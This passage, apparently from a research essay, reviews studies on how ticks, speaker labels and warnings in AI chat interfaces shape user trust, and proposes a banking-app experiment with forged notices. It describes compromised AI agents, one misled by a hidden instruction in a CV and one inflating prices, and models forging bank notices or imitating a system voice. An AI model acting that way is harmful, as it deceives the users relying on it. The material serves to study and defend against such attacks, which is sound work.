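A tick on a bank balance could cause the same confusion. A label such as "matches ledger, 14:02" should be less confusing, but that would need testing too.

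People can also keep trusting a mark after the checking behind it becomes careless. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university students who received AI-written study materials labelled as checked by an expert. The students used the label as a shortcut, and trusted it because they knew the checker from tutorials. The paper warns that checking may become hurried as the amount of material grows, and recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. Automated checking avoids the problem of fatigue, but a bank could still loosen its matching rules without telling anyone, and users would see the same tick.

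### What a mark does to unmarked statements

A bank can put a tick only on statements it can check, so most answers would mix marked and unmarked text. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied a similar mixture of news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They argued that if fact-checkers warn about some false headlines, readers may reasonably conclude that the others have passed a check.

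A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose fact-checkers examine a share c of all headlines, make no mistakes and put a warning on every false one they find. Every true headline lacks a warning, but so does a share 1 − c of the false ones. A missing warning should therefore multiply the odds that a headline is true by 1/(1 − c). If fact-checkers examine three-quarters of headlines, a headline that had a 50% chance of being true has an 80% chance once readers see that it carries no warning. If fact-checkers also put "TRUE" on the headlines that pass, an unmarked headline is one they haven't examined, so its chance stays at 50%.

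In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. For one group, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average score of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average for false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229. This increase is tiny, but it could still matter because there may be many more unmarked falsehoods than marked ones.

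The second study used a large red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 social media users whether they would consider sharing each headline, so it measured intentions rather than actual sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" on some headlines.

| Headline | No stamps shown | Some stamped "FALSE" | Some stamped "FALSE", some "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
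| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the unstamped ones, including false ones. When "TRUE" stamps were added, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps. The instructions had explained the stamps, but 16.0% of people who saw both kinds still thought unstamped headlines had passed a check.

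A bank that ticks matching balances and leaves everything else unmarked is using the equivalent of "TRUE" stamps alone, which no group in these studies saw. Under the same simple assumptions, a missing tick should multiply the odds that a statement is true by 1 − c, so a statement with a 50% chance of being true would drop to 20%. Users would then unfairly doubt the model's sentence about the rent, which has no tick because no program can check it.

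The opposite could also happen, because headlines come from different publishers, while the sentences in a chat answer seem to come from one speaker. A tick on £1,204.50 might make the unmarked claim "enough to cover Friday's rent" more believable, as Solatorio feared with number badges. Nobody appears to have measured whether a tick that indicates a match with a record changes how much people believe the unmarked sentences around it.

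Some experiments have marked parts of AI answers by their estimated reliability. Warren and colleagues describe one in which highlighting phrases according to their factual accuracy made answers easier to check and raised trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Following the headline study, a bank could label unchecked sentences "not checked" so that customers don't have to guess what a missing tick means. In a long answer, though, these labels might fill most of the screen.

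### Labels that name the author

Browser users mostly overlooked the company name, but people can also read and believe a label without changing how they respond. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

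The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (95% interval −2.89 to +0.80), and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, −1.73 to +1.96). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Yet 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it, and 89.3% of those who saw the false human label believed that one.

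*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) compared labelled and unlabelled text in a sample chosen to represent UK adults. According to its full title, the label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, recruited volunteers online, and their label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the doubt that an AI label would otherwise raise.

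Readers can judge an argument about college sport on its merits, whoever wrote it, but a bank customer's only reason to believe "we have limited your account" is that the bank sent it. Speaker labels might therefore matter more in banking than they did in the study by Gallegos and colleagues.

Mixing human and AI text may also change how people read a label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing. In a chat window that combines ledger entries with model output, customers should similarly notice the difference in source if they know there are two sources.

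There is very little evidence on icons and fonts. In *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI*, Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi had nine students use ChatGPT and three imitations with different avatars, one of which also had a different font. A researcher secretly copied ChatGPT's replies into the imitations. Five of the seven students whose results counted named the imitation with a mechanical-looking logo and a robotic font among the least trustworthy. Some of them gave reasons other than its appearance, such as the content of the replies, and seven people are too few to guide a design.

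### Noticing a deceptive agent

The closest study to an attack in a chat window is by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*. They had 303 people complete realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent ranked job candidates using a CV with a hidden instruction, and another inflated the price of a travel option to favour a competitor. Each person did three tasks under one of three warning designs:

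| Warning | Noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small icon and warning beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A dialog that interrupted the task when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Three-quarters of people reported nothing unusual afterwards, even when a dialog had stopped them at the suspicious output. The dialog helped most where checking was easy. For cover letters, 6.3% of people noticed something with the opening notice and 40% with the dialog, but for travel bookings the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack said they felt safer because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

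The figures measure what people reported noticing, not whether they accepted the rigged result. None of the attacks was a forged system notice, and because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would have suspected an honest agent. The precision of the percentages is also unclear, because the text describes three groups of about 100 people while the tables give 183, 60 and 60.

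Users who are aware of a risk may not act on it. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser tool that flagged worrying replies, such as flattery or overconfidence. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not necessarily change. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) recorded what 15 people did after advice from a good and a bad cybersecurity chatbot. The title, apparently a participant's remark, describes someone who knew the advice was wrong but followed it.

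### The missing experiment

Researchers could build a practice banking app with an AI assistant and give each participant £50 in it. Over two weeks, participants would pay pretend bills, ask about their balance and respond to notices, then keep whatever money was left. Most notices would be genuine, but a few would be forgeries inside the assistant's messages, and participants who obeyed one would lose money.

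Each participant would use one of these designs, and the forgery would copy the genuine notice as closely as a model could:

| Design | Genuine notice | Forged notice |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | Plain text in the conversation | The same kind of text |
| Speaker label | A separate bubble with the bank's name and icon | "Notice from your bank" in the assistant's bubble |
| Checked box | A coloured box with "matches ledger, 14:02" | The same words and a typed tick, without the box |
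| Reserved strip | An alert above the conversation | An alert in the bubble while the strip shows "No account alerts" |
| Separate screen | A screen that waits for a response | A request for approval in the bubble |

The main result would be the share of forged notices that people acted on, for example by sending money or entering a passcode. Opening the bank's own menu to check would count as a safe response. The researchers would also have to report the share of genuine notices that people acted on, because otherwise a design that led everyone to ignore all notices would get a perfect score. If people acted on 30% of forged notices and 90% of genuine ones with one design, and 10% and 50% with another, the second would prevent more fraud, but people would not act on half the genuine notices.

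The first forgery should arrive after at least a week of genuine notices, when people have stopped paying close attention. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the main weakness of the 2007 browser study, in which everyone was told to look for fakes. Only half the participants should read an explanation of the mark. Some forgeries should be reassuring ("Payment completed") and others frightening, since people may check them differently. A few should include an excuse for the missing mark, such as "verification is temporarily unavailable".

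If each person saw one forgery, the researchers would need about 290 people per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Five designs would take about 1,450 people, fewer than Gallegos and colleagues recruited. Showing each person more forgeries would reduce the number of people needed but teach them to expect forgeries. Participants would have to agree in advance to some deception, and the researchers would explain the forgeries at the end.

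### Phones, screen readers and voice

Many people would see these notices on a phone, but Li and colleagues excluded phones, and Warren's participants saw only a picture of a phone conversation. Phones have no mouse pointer and little room for a reserved strip, so the app should run on participants' own phones, where they will sometimes read a notice in a queue or on a bus.

Coloured marks pose a more basic problem for people who use a screen reader, which reads the contents of the screen aloud or sends them to a braille display. Someone who can't see a coloured box needs the developer to attach a description such as "verified by your bank". But a model can write those words too, and the screen reader would read both in the same voice, so the mark would be easy to forge in speech even if no model could forge it on the screen.

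Position is also less useful to people who use screen readers or magnifiers. Someone moving from message to message with a screen reader may never reach a strip at the top, and someone who magnifies the screen may not see it. People who can't distinguish red from green may not be able to tell a warning box from a confirmation.

The app could instead offer a gesture or keyboard shortcut that reads out only system statements. The model would have no way to respond to it, just as ordinary Windows programs can't intercept Ctrl+Alt+Delete. The app could also play a short sound before each genuine notice, since text in a message can't produce one. However, a braille user who keeps the sound off would miss it.

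A voice assistant could read system statements in a second voice. This should work if the model supplies text and the app chooses the voice. But some models produce speech directly and might imitate the second voice, so a bank would do better to send important notices to the customer's phone screen as well. That wouldn't much help a customer who is blind or driving.

The experiment needs separate groups for people who use screen readers and voice assistants, with designs made for them. Including a few in the main sample would not be enough. If they made up 1% of it and all of them obeyed every forged notice, the overall share of forgeries acted on would rise by less than one percentage point. Finding 290 screen-reader users per design would be hard, so each person could try several designs in random order.
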